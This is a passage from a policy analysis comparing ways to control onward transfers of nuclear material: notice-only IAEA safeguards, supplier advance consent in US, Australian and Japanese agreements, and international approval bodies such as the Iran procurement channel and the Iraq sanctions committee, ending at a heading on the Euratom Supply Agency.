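B again has 20 tonnes of used fuel containing about 200 kilograms of plutonium, roughly 200 times the threshold. C has no nuclear weapons and has accepted full-scope safeguards. B wants to start loading the casks on 1 June and does not need any supplier's consent.

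| Date | Event | What the IAEA learns or may do |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Last normal day for B's notice | Learns the contents, destination and timetable |
| 1 June | B starts loading the casks | May check the fuel and seal the casks, after giving B at least 24 hours' notice of the inspection |
| 10 June | The ship leaves | Hears from B if there may have been a loss, for example after a significant delay |
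| 20 July | The ship arrives, C takes responsibility, and C's own notice is due at the latest | Learns where and when C will unpack; ends safeguards on the fuel under B's agreement and applies them under C's |
| 25 July | C unpacks the casks | May check the seals and the fuel |
| 30 July | B's inventory report for June is due | Learns what B has taken off its books |
| 30 August | C's inventory report for July is due | Learns what C has added to its books |

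The Agency receives two advance notices and two accounting reports on the same fuel, from governments with different interests, and may have inspected it in both countries. To hide a theft in transit, someone would have to falsify the records in both countries or replace the fuel without disturbing the seals. The states on the shipping route do not report, because the agreement does not make them responsible for material only passing through.

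Casks are easier to match than plutonium, because B has probably never measured the plutonium in its used fuel. The model agreement lets operators calculate it from how much power the reactor generated, and C may not get a direct measurement until it dissolves the fuel. If C then finds 194 kilograms instead of 200, someone may have stolen 6 kilograms, or B's estimate may have been 3 per cent too high. Intact seals and the right number of fuel assemblies would suggest that the estimate was wrong. The quality of the data still depends on the two governments, as the IAEA acknowledges in its guide on providing information, which calls state declarations the basis of its verification work.

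If the figures do not match, the Agency can ask either state to clarify its report and can investigate the difference through routine inspections. If the explanations are inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may cover places that inspectors do not normally visit, though the state must agree to the extra access. If the state refuses and the Board decides that the action is essential and urgent for verification, the Board can call on the state to act without delay. If the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted the material, it can report this to the United Nations Security Council. The state cannot take that finding to arbitration, although it can take many other disputes under the agreement.

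The Board might even be able to ask B to hold the casks. Paragraph 93 rules out delay caused by the Agency's response to the notice, but a call for urgent action would rest on a different clause. The Board would need a verification problem to justify such a call, however, such as evidence that the casks do not contain what B declared. It could not act merely because it expected C to become dangerous in ten years. If the fuel is what B says it is and C will keep it under safeguards, the Agency has no grounds to object.

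The system also works when the destination is a nuclear-weapon state, if that state chooses to take part. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires American importers to give notice of shipments above the threshold if the material was under IAEA safeguards in the country it came from. All this puts little burden on B, which can give its two weeks' notice while it prepares the shipment, whereas requesting American consent could delay the shipment for months.

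### Drug precursors, where the importer can object

Under the system for controlling drug precursors, a government that receives notice of a shipment can also stop it. Precursors are chemicals used to make drugs, though many also have ordinary industrial uses. Under the 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking, a government can formally ask to be notified of precursor exports to its territory before they leave, and exporting governments must then do so. The importing government can check whether the buyer is genuine, and suspend or stop the shipment if it is not. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body of 13 independent experts, runs the online system that carries the notices, but the importing government decides whether to stop a shipment.

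This works much like an objection window, although the convention requires only that notice come before the export and does not set a number of days. If the importer does not reply, the convention does not stop the shipment, though an exporting government may choose to wait for an answer.

The INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025) reports that 122 governments had asked for such notices by November 2024. In the preceding year, 65 exporting countries and territories sent about 34,400 of them. Importers objected to 8 per cent, or roughly 2,750, up from 5 per cent the year before. Most objections were administrative, and importers later released most of the shipments after finding no evidence of a crime. UN News (2026) reported a similar volume for 2025, with more than 34,000 planned shipments.

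The objection rate is therefore a poor measure of how much diversion the system prevents. It includes many paperwork problems, and it leaves out smugglers who never placed an order because they knew that someone would check it. Individual cases are better evidence. United Nations in Ukraine reports that in March 2025 governments used the system to stop the diversion of 3 tons of a chemical used to make fentanyl. According to the INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), that amount could have yielded between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl. The chemical had been under the convention's controls only since the previous December, and before then nobody had to give notice.

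An objection window protects an importing country only if its authorities read the notices. The INCB counts about 500,000 notices since 2006, of which importing authorities have viewed 85 per cent. Roughly 75,000 went unread, so importers could not use their power to object to those shipments. The INCB also does some checking that needs no veto. It collects governments' estimates of their countries' legitimate annual need for certain precursors, and it asks a government to explain when planned shipments approach or exceed its estimate. This resembles an IAEA query and depends just as much on what governments report. More than 45 countries and territories have not revised some of their estimates for over ten years.

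The convention gives the power to object to the importing government, which could ban the chemical from its own territory anyway. In the nuclear example, the equivalent power would belong to C, which can already decline the cargo. No party to the convention gives an outsider a say over its trade, so the membership of 191 states and the European Union does not contradict the claim that a veto puts states off joining.

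That arrangement suits drug control because the suspect is usually a private smuggler whom the importing government wants to catch. In a nuclear retransfer, the government of C may be the party that A distrusts. Protecting A would require giving the power to object to A or to an international body, and the non-aligned objections to outside control would then apply to that power too.

### Whether a warning is enough

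The main objection to notice is that it records a bad transfer without preventing it. In the example above, the IAEA has a detailed record of the shipment by 30 August, but C still has 200 kilograms of plutonium. Supporters reply that a shipment between inspected sites does no harm unless C diverts the material, and that the stated aim of safeguards is to detect diversion in time and to deter it "by the risk of early detection". Proposals to have exporters report the location or diversion of AI chips rest on similar reasoning.

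The reply is more convincing for nuclear material than it would be for drug precursors. A trafficker can turn a stolen chemical into drugs and sell them before anyone investigates, so the importer has to stop the shipment or lose it. Used fuel stays in C for years, and the Agency can check it repeatedly. If C only stores the fuel, the model agreement allows up to 50 person-days of routine inspection a year at the store. The limit rises to 450 person-days if C handles B's 200 kilograms of plutonium in a reprocessing plant, where some inspections may be unannounced.

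How well notice works depends on how quickly C could use the material. Suppose B had sent separated plutonium and C diverted it on the day it arrived, 20 July. Even at the slow end of the IAEA's planning estimate, C could have weapon components by 10 August, almost three weeks before its accounting report was due. For separated plutonium, the warning has to come from inspectors at the plant, because the paperwork will probably arrive too late. The case for notice alone is considerably stronger for used fuel, which C would have to reprocess first.

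Notice also gives little protection against a state that openly withdraws from the NPT. The model agreement remains in force only while the state belongs to the treaty. If C withdrew five years after the shipment, the IAEA would know how much plutonium C had received from B but would lose its right under that agreement to inspect it. Although other governments would have had three months' warning, the material would already be in C. If A had held a right of consent and foreseen the danger, it could have refused to let B send the fuel to C.

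## The case for consent given in advance

A supplier that reviews every shipment spends most of its time on requests it has no reason to refuse. If state B sends used fuel to the same plant in state C every spring, the supplier, state A, will ask the same questions each year and probably get the same answers. With advance consent, A can review the transfers once and approve, for example, all the used fuel that B will send to that plant over 30 years. B then only has to report what it ships. Licence exceptions similarly spare some American chip exporters an application.

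Suppose A gives such an approval in 2026 and discovers a smuggling network in C in 2038. If A were deciding case by case, it could leave B's next request unanswered. With advance consent, B makes no request, and the casks go unless A stops them. To do that, A must withdraw its approval from a government that has planned its reactors around it. That is a bigger diplomatic step than delaying a reply, so A formally keeps its veto but will probably use it less.

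### What supporters and critics expect

Advance consent appeals to buyers mainly because it lets them know years ahead where their used fuel can go. Glasgow, Teplinsky and Markus (2012), in *Nuclear Export Controls*, the Pillsbury comparison prepared for an industry association, point out that countries new to nuclear power typically do not want to build expensive long-term storage, so they will probably have to send their fuel abroad. A late answer from the supplier can disrupt that plan as badly as a refusal, because a reactor with a full storage pool eventually has to shut down. The industry has an interest in fewer controls, but delays can cause this problem even if the supplier approves every request.

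Supporters also want officials to focus on hard cases. Before 1978, the United States reviewed retransfers one at a time, using a form called the MB-10. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, quotes a law journal's finding that officials granted these requests "almost as a matter of course". A supporter could conclude that individual reviews of trusted partners produce paperwork but few refusals. Greenberg, who opposes advance consent, points out that Congress instead concluded from the same record that the reviews lacked standards, and added them.

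Better relations are harder to count as a benefit, because giving advance consent to one partner can cause resentment in others. Varnum, in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation*, calls the "blanket consent" given to Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), Japan and India a problematic precedent that South Korea wanted to follow. When she wrote, Washington and Seoul had just postponed talks on renewing their agreement. South Korea wanted to enrich and reprocess American-obligated material at home, and the United States wanted to keep the 1974 terms. A supplier that gives advance consent to some allies has to explain to the others why it trusts them less, which it can avoid doing under case-by-case review.

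Critics object mainly that A uses up its veto before it knows the facts that would justify a refusal. Greenberg seems to go too far in seeing no real distinction between an agreement that permits reprocessing from the start and one that never required approval for it. An approval can cover only particular plants, leave out the return of the plutonium and reserve a right to suspend, and B would face none of these limits if the agreement had never mentioned reprocessing. But the fewer limits A includes, the closer it comes to having no veto.

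### Japan, from single shipments to thirty years

In August 1978, Japan asked to send used fuel to Britain for reprocessing. Its request became the first subsequent arrangement that the United States approved under the 1978 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. That autumn, Carter administration officials told a House subcommittee that they would consider every such request case by case. The House report on the Act had called for even more restraint. It recommended that, at least for an interim period, requests be approved only where there was a "compelling need", such as a severe shortage of storage with no other reasonable solution.

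This policy ended with the Carter presidency. In July 1981, President Reagan announced that the United States would not "inhibit or set back" civil reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programmes where it posed no proliferation risk. In June 1982, the State Department said it would grant long-term approvals for "specific, carefully defined programs". By September, Ambassador Richard Kennedy was telling Congress that the administration was offering Japan and Euratom long-term arrangements for reprocessing. Other partners could expect advance consent to send used fuel to Britain and France.

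Sweden and Norway received the first approvals, in 1984. For 30 years they could send American-obligated used fuel to two named plants, Sellafield in Britain and La Hague in France, without asking again. Britain and France already had nuclear weapons. The United States did not approve the return of the separated plutonium in advance, so it could still decide whether Sweden or Norway would ever hold any. Even Greenberg calls these limits a "saving grace", though he thinks the agreements made similar approvals possible for countries with weaker claims.

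Japan obtained much more. The agreement that President Reagan sent to Congress in November 1987 kept the consent clauses that the law requires, but an attached implementing agreement gave that consent in advance for the life of the main agreement. It gave 30 years' consent to shipments of used fuel to Europe and, according to Greenberg, also allowed Japan to reprocess at home and to use the plutonium. The approved programme included plants that did not yet exist. Japan still needed separate approval to bring plutonium back from Europe by sea. Kerr and Nikitin report that the Department of Energy granted this for 30 years too, effective October 1988.

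The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Department opposed the agreement, as did Senator John Glenn, a principal sponsor of the 1978 Act. The Senate rejected a resolution of disapproval by 53 votes to 30, and the agreement entered into force in July 1988.

The agreement's 30-year term ran out in July 2018. Kerr and Nikitin list it as remaining in force until one party ends it. If the consent lasts as long as the agreement, as Greenberg describes, an approval that Congress debated as a 30-year commitment now has no end date. But either side can now leave without waiting for a term to expire, and the United States could use that option to ask for new conditions.

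### Euratom and the agreement of 1996

The United States had less control to give up in Europe. It began cooperating with Euratom in 1958, and the early agreements gave it no right of consent over reprocessing inside the Community. The 1978 Act required the President to renegotiate existing agreements to meet the new standards, and it allowed exports to Euratom to continue for only two years unless he extended the period. The Europeans agreed to talk but were reluctant to reopen terms that suited them. Successive Presidents extended the period every year until the mid-1990s, which greatly weakened the threat to cut off supplies.

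The two sides finally signed a new agreement in November 1995, and it entered into force on 12 April 1996. Greenberg considers it the weakest of the series. Under Article 8, he writes, Euratom may reprocess at any facility it designates, at any time during the 30-year term. The Japanese agreement at least contained consent clauses, even though an attachment gave the consent in advance, whereas he finds no consent rights in the European one. His criticism is fair if we measure the agreement against the 1978 Act. But the United States lost little control over reprocessing in Europe, because it had hardly any before 1996.

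Used fuel counts as retransferred only when it leaves the Community. Euratom is a single party to the agreement, so fuel that goes from a German reactor to a French plant stays within the partner's jurisdiction. Section 123 calls for American consent to a retransfer, and on Greenberg's reading the 1996 agreement fails to preserve that requirement. Britain has left Euratom and has its own 123 agreement, in force since 31 December 2020, so a shipment from France to Sellafield now passes from one agreement to another.

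The 30-year term ended on 12 April 2026, but the agreement continues. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists it with "rolling 5-year extensions", and Kerr and Nikitin, writing in September 2026, also say it renews automatically every five years. The current extension should therefore run to April 2031. Neither government had to renegotiate, and Congress did not have to review the terms again.

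### India's two plants

India and the United States had a long dispute over used fuel at Tarapur before they negotiated their 2008 agreement. In that agreement, the United States gave India consent in principle to reprocess American-supplied material and material produced with it. To use the consent, India first had to build a new national reprocessing plant and operate it under IAEA safeguards.

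The two governments agreed on the procedures in the arrangement they signed on 30 July 2010. It covers two new plants, and American officials may visit them and receive information about how India protects them against theft and sabotage. India needs a new arrangement to reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors anywhere else, and that arrangement must also go to Congress.

These conditions address part of the critics' complaint about timing. The United States gave its consent before the plants existed, as it did with some of Japan's, but India cannot use the consent until the safeguards are in place. The condition covers facts that A can define in advance, such as whether inspectors have access to the plant, but not facts that A cannot foresee. The agreement runs for 40 years, until December 2048, and then renews every ten years, so the United States is relying on its judgement of 2008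 and 2010 for decades.

Varnum reports that the agreement drew strong international criticism, and she describes the reprocessing right as even more controversial than India's exemption from the NSG's rules.

### Australia, as supplier and as buyer

Australia sells uranium only to states that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with it. The 2023–24 annual report of the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office lists 25 such agreements, covering 43 countries and Taiwan. A partner needs Australia's prior consent to transfer the material to a third party, to enrich it to 20 per cent or more, or to reprocess it. If a partner breaches the agreement, Australia can have the material removed.

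Australia has given Euratom and Japan consent to reprocessing "on a programmatic basis". Their operators can separate plutonium from Australian-obligated fuel without a new request each time, on the understanding that the plutonium will go into new reactor fuel. Shipments within the European Union also don't need consent as third-party transfers, because a single agreement covers all 27 members. Britain was covered by this arrangement until the end of 2020, and ASNO now records some shipments that it used to treat as internal to Euratom. ASNO's summary of the agreements gives prior consent as the condition for other transfers to third parties and lists no states that need only give notice.

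Advance consent therefore requires a lot of accounting from ASNO. Partners must send it regular reports, consent requests, and documents for each transfer and receipt. It compares these with its own calculations of what reactors and processing plants should have consumed or produced. Each year it publishes how much Australian-obligated material exists, in what form and in which countries, and how much moved to each stage of the fuel cycle. At the end of 2023 the total was about 239,000 tonnes, most of it depleted uranium. Used fuel contained 232 tonnes of plutonium, in ten locations counting the European Union as one. Another 11.1 tonnes of plutonium, all held in the European Union, Japan and Britain, had been through a reprocessing plant.

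These are also the places where Australia's standing consent applies or used to apply. We cannot tell from the figures whether consent led to more reprocessing, since Europe and Japan had large reprocessing programmes for their own reasons. But the figures do show that a supplier can stop deciding case by case and still know roughly where its material is. ASNO's tables don't include the number of requests it received or refused, so they are better evidence of how well Australia keeps its accounts than of how it uses its veto.

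Australia also buys nuclear fuel, and as a buyer it faces the case-by-case review that Europe avoids. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025), a notice in the Federal Register, concerns 186 used fuel assemblies from Australia's OPAL research reactor near Sydney. They contained about 425 kilograms of American-obligated uranium and 4 kilograms of plutonium. To send them to La Hague, Australia needed the full section 131 review, including a report to Congress. Apperley (2025) reports that used fuel from OPAL left for France on 3–4 September, and this was probably the same fuel.

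A European utility can have its own American-obligated fuel reprocessed at La Hague without any such review. If the plant is safe enough for tonnes of European plutonium, a separate study of Australia's 4 kilograms can add little to what Washington knows about the plant. The review did let the United States set terms for this material. The plutonium is to go into fuel for civilian power plants in France or elsewhere in the European Union, unless it is disposed of on terms acceptable to the United States.

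### Does a thirty-year approval give "timely warning"?

The legal dispute over advance consent is mostly about section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act. For newer reprocessing plants, the section requires officials to judge that an approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation, giving foremost consideration to timely warning of a diversion.

Greenberg argues that nobody can make this judgement 30 years ahead. The statute requires officials to compare the risk with the one "at the time that approval is requested". They can do that for fuel to be reprocessed this year, but hardly for fuel to be reprocessed in 2050. He also relies on the word "subsequent". Congress described these approvals as later decisions made under an agreement, and an approval granted with the agreement leaves nothing to decide later. In 1988, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government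 for Congress, reached a similar conclusion about Japan. It did not believe that anyone could be confident of timely warning over 30 years in which technology, safeguards and political relations would all change. It did not rule out that some other long-term consent might be lawful.

The text can be read to allow advance consent. Section 123 requires the "prior approval" of the United States for reprocessing, and an approval given years earlier is still prior. Timely warning is the foremost consideration in a broader judgement about risk, but Congress did not make it a separate test that every approval must pass.

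A second disagreement is about what counts as warning. For Japan, the Reagan administration considered industrial and scientific capabilities, available nuclear material, and political and trade indicators, among other things. Greenberg dismisses this as "the whole ball of wax", but it has a sensible basis, since a government that intends to build a bomb may change its leaders, alliances or purchases long before it touches any plutonium. If such signs count, the United States might have years of warning about Japan even though Japan could convert separated plutonium into weapon components within weeks.

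Leonard Weiss, an aide to Senator Glenn, studied the history of the Act and concluded that Congress meant an "essentially" technical standard, based on how quickly a state could make a weapon from the diverted material. The GAO would not go quite that far but called conversion time "crucial". Greenberg, who takes their side, argues that officials already weigh politics when they judge the overall risk of proliferation, so Congress would have had no reason to mention timely warning separately if it covered the same ground. The House report also warned that a "sudden political shock" might be enough to push a state into making weapons, which suggests that its drafters did not want to depend on political signs.

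Under the technical reading, it is hard to see how any reprocessing plant in a state without nuclear weapons could pass, however often the United States reviewed it, because conversion takes so little time once plutonium is separated. Congress could have banned such approvals but did not, which counts against that reading. The redundancy argument shows that officials must look at conversion time separately, but not that politics is irrelevant to how much warning the United States would get. On balance, the critics seem to have a stronger case against a single judgement that covers 30 years than against counting political signs at all.

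The dispute matters most for Japan, because it has no nuclear weapons and could separate the plutonium on its own territory. The United States had approved reprocessing for Sweden and Norway only in Britain and France, and it could apply the test if Sweden or Norway asked for its plutonium back.

No court has settled the question. Opponents challenged the Swedish and Norwegian agreements in *Cranston v. Reagan*, but a federal district court dismissed the case as a political question in 1985, and nobody appealed. Greenberg concedes that the policy is probably safe from legal challenge, because courts owed deference to the government's reading of unclear statutes and Congress had accepted such agreements for years. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule of deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, but Congress's record of acceptance still stands, and courts are still reluctant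 to rule on foreign policy. A President who shared Greenberg's view could return to case-by-case consent in new agreements.

### What the supplier can still do

| Partner | What the United States approved in advance | How it can still intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Norway (1984) | Reprocessing at Sellafield and La Hague | Refuse the return of plutonium; end the consent in exceptional circumstances |
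| Japan (1988) | Reprocessing in Europe and Japan, and use of the plutonium | Suspend the consent in extreme circumstances; end the agreement |
| Euratom (1996) | Reprocessing at any plant that Euratom designates | Suspend or end cooperation after a material violation; end the agreement when a term expires |
| India (2010) | Reprocessing at two new plants under IAEA safeguards | Refuse consent for any further plant |

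The most useful power is probably the right to decide on anything outside the approved class. It takes little effort to use, because the partner has to come back and ask. The United States used it when Japan wanted to ship plutonium home by sea, although it then gave another 30 years' consent. A supplier that defines the class narrowly will get more of these requests, but buyers will lose some of the predictability they wanted.

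Suspension is the nearest substitute for refusing a shipment. Under the Japanese agreement, the United States may suspend its consent only in "the most extreme circumstances of exceptional concern". The decision must come from the highest levels of government, and the suspension may go no further and last no longer than necessary. Greenberg calls this practically unworkable, but it does let the United States act on a serious security concern without first accusing Japan of breaking the agreement. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes a right under the Euratom agreement to suspend or end cooperation after a "material violation". Using that right requires an accusation and puts much more than reprocessing at stake.

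There is no sign that the United States has ever suspended an advance consent. Greenberg mentions no case in his history of the policy, and he would have had every reason to include one. This could mean that the clauses are too difficult to use, but it is equally consistent with the supporters' claim that the United States picked partners who gave it no cause to suspend consent. The partners were mostly close allies, so we can learn little from the record about how a suspension would work against a government determined to continue.

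The United States can stop exporting to a partner that breaks its agreement, whether or not it gave consent in advance. Otherwise, its best opportunity to change the terms comes when an agreement expires. Norway's 30-year agreement was due to expire in 2014, and the next one entered into force only in January 2017, after Congress had approved it. An agreement that renews automatically gives the supplier this opportunity only if the supplier decides to end it. To end the Euratom agreement without alleging a violation, the United States would have to give notice by October 2030, six months before the current extension expires in April 2031.

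## The case for letting an international body decide

Suppliers decide who gets consent in advance, and they give it to partners they trust. Australia needed a full American review to send used fuel containing 4 kilograms of plutonium to La Hague, while European utilities send American-obligated fuel there without one. Supporters of an international body want the same officials to ask the same questions about both shipments. They distrust a supplier's veto because the supplier can use it to reward allies, protect its own industry or extract unrelated concessions from the buyer.

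The IAEA's founders planned something like this. Under the Agency's Statute, a government could hand nuclear material to the Agency, which would pass it to projects approved by its Board of Governors. The donor could not choose the project, and the Agency could not attach political, economic or military conditions incompatible with the Statute. A government that supplied fuel this way would have had no veto that it could misuse. In practice, the main suppliers preferred to sell directly, on their own conditions.

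A common body could also stop suppliers from undercutting one another. If the body refused to let state B pass state A's fuel to state C, B could not take its next order to a more lenient supplier, because every supplier would need the same body's approval.

But governments may still behave like suppliers when they sit on a committee. If every member must approve a transfer, each has a veto, and B has to satisfy A's rivals as well as A. If blocking a transfer requires every member's agreement, doubtful transfers go through whenever the members disagree.

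### What the IAEA could hold back

Article XII.A.5 of the Statute gives the Agency two powers over reprocessing. It may approve the means of reprocessing, "solely" to ensure that they do not lend themselves to military diversion and meet health and safety standards. It may also require a state to deposit with it any recovered plutonium the state does not need for research or for reactors built or under construction.

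Suppose B recovers 200 kilograms of plutonium and names reactors that need 150. The Agency could demand the other 50 to prevent stockpiling, but would have to return it promptly once B had an eligible use for it. Because B chooses the reactors, it might have no excess if it were building many of them.

Both powers apply only to the Agency's own projects and to arrangements where the parties have asked for its safeguards, and only to the extent relevant to the project or arrangement. The Statute sets no deadline for either. The Board decides such questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, and abstentions do not count. In June 2026, it voted 21 to 3, with ten abstentions, to call on Iran to disclose its uranium stockpile, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). China and Russia voted against, but neither has a veto on the Board.

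If the Agency does nothing, B cannot reprocess where the approval power applies. Under the other power, however, B keeps its surplus plutonium unless the Agency asks for it.

The Agency appears never to have used the deposit power. Between 1978 and 1982, government experts tried to turn it into a system of international plutonium storage, but they could not agree on the terms, including when the Agency should release the plutonium it held. In 1997, nine states with civil plutonium programmes settled for publishing their holdings each year, a form of notification.

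There seems to be no published case of the Agency refusing a reprocessing method either. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), which sets out the safeguards rules known as INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, cites Article XII.A.5 only to call it "desirable" that safeguards continue on material produced with supplied fuel. Under these rules, the Agency reviews a plant's design only to ensure that safeguards will work there, and it may not ask a state to stop building or running a plant without an explicit decision of the Board.

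These rules did give the Agency a real hold over shipments. Under paragraph 28, safeguarded material may not leave a state until the Agency "has satisfied itself" that at least one of four conditions applies:

- The material is going back to the state that supplied it. If B has used the fuel in a reactor, this generally requires that someone has separated out the plutonium, or that safeguards on the plutonium have ended.
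- The shipment qualifies for a temporary suspension of safeguards, because it is small or because the states have put substitute material under safeguards.
- The Agency has arranged to safeguard the material in C.
- C will apply other safeguards that the Agency accepts as broadly equivalent. This option is not open for material supplied through an Agency project.

B's 200 kilograms of plutonium far exceed the limit of one effective kilogram for small amounts. If the fuel is going for reprocessing, B and C could suspend safeguards on the plutonium for up to six months by offering highly enriched uranium in its place. They would need about 222 kilograms at 90 per cent enrichment (200 ÷ 0.9), and few buyers of reactor fuel own that much. B's practical option is to send the fuel to a state where the Agency will apply safeguards. If the Agency has never reviewed the design of C's plant, it must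 also do that first.

Paragraph 28 has no time limit, so if the Agency does not answer, the fuel stays in B. It also does not mention a vote. The rules elsewhere name the Board when the Board must decide, so the Agency's staff can probably clear a shipment themselves.

The rule in INFCIRC/66 is the closest nuclear trade has come to having a neutral body block transfers by default, but it applies to few states. It binds a state only as far as the state's safeguards agreement incorporates it. Most states later accepted comprehensive safeguards agreements, which require only notice of a transfer. Agreements based on INFCIRC/66 now matter mainly for India, Israel and Pakistan.

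There seems to be no public case of the Agency stopping a shipment under paragraph 28. This is only weak evidence that it never did, because the same rules forbid it from telling other states what it learns through safeguards. The rule might also have worked without a refusal, if states arranged the safeguards before applying.

The rule treats all buyers alike, as supporters of a common body want, but only because it leaves out any doubts about C that safeguards do not settle.

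### The procurement channel for Iran

The Security Council later created a body that could refuse a sale on broader grounds. In July 2015 it unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers. The resolution generally required states to get the Council's approval before selling Iran goods on the NSG's lists. The Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) explains that the requirement also covered related services, some Iranian investments abroad, and even goods that would be in Iran only for an exhibition.

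Only governments could apply, so companies had to go through them. The Council passed each proposal to a working group of China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, coordinated by the European Union. The group had 20 working days, extendable to 30, and could recommend approval only by consensus, so a single objection was enough to stop a sale. Under the JCPOA, a member that did not object in that time did not prevent consensus.

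Two members could refer a negative recommendation to the Joint Commission, the agreement's governing body, which had 10 working days to decide. The Commission also needed consensus, so the government that had objected could object again. Under paragraph 16 of the resolution, the Commission's recommendation stood unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within 5 working days. A permanent member that maintained its objection could therefore make it final, because it could veto any such resolution.

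The Council's facilitator, an ambassador chosen each year to manage this work, reported the results. Frazier (2024), in *Seventeenth six-month report of the Facilitator*, counted 52 proposals since January 2016. The channel took 50 calendar days on average, about the same as the 35 working days the procedure allowed without a referral. Pecsteen de Buytswerve (2019), in *Eighth six-month report of the Facilitator*, gave earlier totals, and the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)* gave the totals for June 2018, shortly after the United States left the agreement.

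| Totals up to | Proposals | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 37 | 24 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| December 2019 | 44 | 30 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| June 2024 | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The channel approved 71 per cent of all proposals and refused about 10 per cent. Governments withdrew the rest, and may have done so because they expected a refusal or because the deal had collapsed. The channel therefore in effect stopped somewhere between 10 and 29 per cent of proposals.

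Approvals do not seem to have become easier after the United States gave up its seat in May 2018. Of the 34 proposals settled by June 2018, 24 (71 per cent) won approval, compared with 13 of the 18 (72 per cent) settled afterwards. The numbers are small, and the kind of goods that governments proposed may have changed in the meantime.

The number of proposals did fall. According to Iran Watch's *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel*, governments submitted 13 in the first half of 2018, the most in any six months up to then. They submitted 7 in the next eighteen months and 8 in the four and a half years after that. Iran had already struggled to find banks that would finance its purchases, as the Washington Institute notes, and from November 2018 much of the trade that the channel could approve was punishable under American law. The United States probably prevented more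 sales with its own sanctions than it had with its vote.

The channel could refuse only transfers that governments submitted to it. In April 2018 the United Arab Emirates told the United Nations that it had seized four shipments of nuclear items bound for Iran. Iran Watch lists these shipments among alleged cases of trade that bypassed the channel.

Some sales needed only a notice. A supplier that sold equipment or finished low-enriched fuel for light water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, had to tell the Council within ten days of the sale. For certain changes that the JCPOA called for, such as rebuilding the reactor at Arak, the notice was due ten days beforehand. Frazier recorded 14 notices for light water reactors in the six months to June 2024, when no government asked for approval of anything. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)*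 (2025) likewise counted six notices and no proposals in the second half of 2025. Iran already had a Russian-built reactor that needed parts and fuel whatever happened to its other trade, so these counts don't show that the approval requirement had put buyers off.

The Council's approval also did not replace the supplier's consent. Sellers still had to meet the NSG's conditions, and the Procurement Working Group mentioned the supplier's rights over retransfers, which sellers could secure in the Iranian end-use certificate. Iran would still have had to ask the government that sold it a machine before passing that machine on to someone else.

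The channel stopped working when the Council split over whether the channel still had a legal basis. On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. This started a 30-day period after which the earlier United Nations sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing such a resolution. The Council had not adopted one by 27 September.

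The three governments say the earlier sanctions resolutions are in force again. China, Russia and Iran say the notification is void and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's role. The facilitator's mandate ended that day. In December a speaker in the Council said that the "JCPOA Committee does not exist anymore", as quoted in Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

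As of July 2026 the Council had not agreed on a new facilitator, or on a chair for the older sanctions committee that most members regard as restored. The dispute over whether it has been restored has blocked the appointments, according to Security Council Report. China and Russia tried to keep Iran off the agenda but lost by 11 votes to 2, and they could not veto a procedural vote. A company that wants to sell Iran a listed machine tool no longer has a working procedure for approval, so its government has to decide which side of the Council is right about the law.

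### Holds on Iraq's imports

The Council ran a much larger system of this kind for Iraq. In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Resolution 661 banned almost all trade with Iraq and created a committee of all fifteen Council members to oversee the ban. Resolution 986 of 1995 let Iraq sell oil and spend much of the money on civilian goods. The committee reviewed the contracts under this oil-for-food programme, which began in December 1996.

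The fifteen-member body used a no-objection procedure. If no member responded by a short deadline, the seller could ship. Any member could object, or place the contract on hold while it sought more information, and a hold had no expiry date. The other fourteen members could argue with the government that placed a hold but could not outvote it.

The United States placed the great majority of the holds, often with British support. It worried about goods with both civilian and military uses, which include much of what a country needs to repair its water and power systems. By the spring of 2002, contracts worth more than $5 billion were on hold. United Nations officials complained that the damage went beyond the held goods, because a pump awaiting approval in New York could leave the pipes already approved for it unused in a warehouse.

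Two heads of the United Nations humanitarian operation in Iraq, Denis Halliday and Hans von Sponeck, resigned in 1998 and 2000 in protest at the sanctions. The critics' best-known evidence was a 1999 UNICEF survey, which reported that deaths among young children in central and southern Iraq had more than doubled, but surveys after 2003 found no such rise. The complaint about holds does not depend on that figure, because a government could delay a civilian contract for months without persuading anyone else that the goods were dangerous.

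The Council first tried exemptions. In December 1999, Resolution 1284 called for lists of foods, medicines and other basic goods that would no longer need the committee's approval, but all other goods still needed it. In May 2002, Resolution 1409 reversed this approach by adopting a Goods Review List. United Nations and IAEA weapons experts checked contracts against the list, and the committee reviewed only contracts that included listed items. A member could no longer place a hold on other civilian goods just because it had doubts.

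The reform reduced the number of contracts a single government could stop, but each government kept most of its power over listed items. There was little time to see how well the reform worked, because Resolution 1483 lifted the civilian trade ban in May 2003, after the American-led invasion, and the committee ended that November.

Iraq was not a typical buyer. The Council was punishing it, and it had hidden weapons programmes from inspectors, so some of the suspicion was reasonable. But the committee still shows how a common body can apply mainly one member's policy, because its rules let Washington hold a contract without convincing anyone.

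### The Euratom Supply Agency

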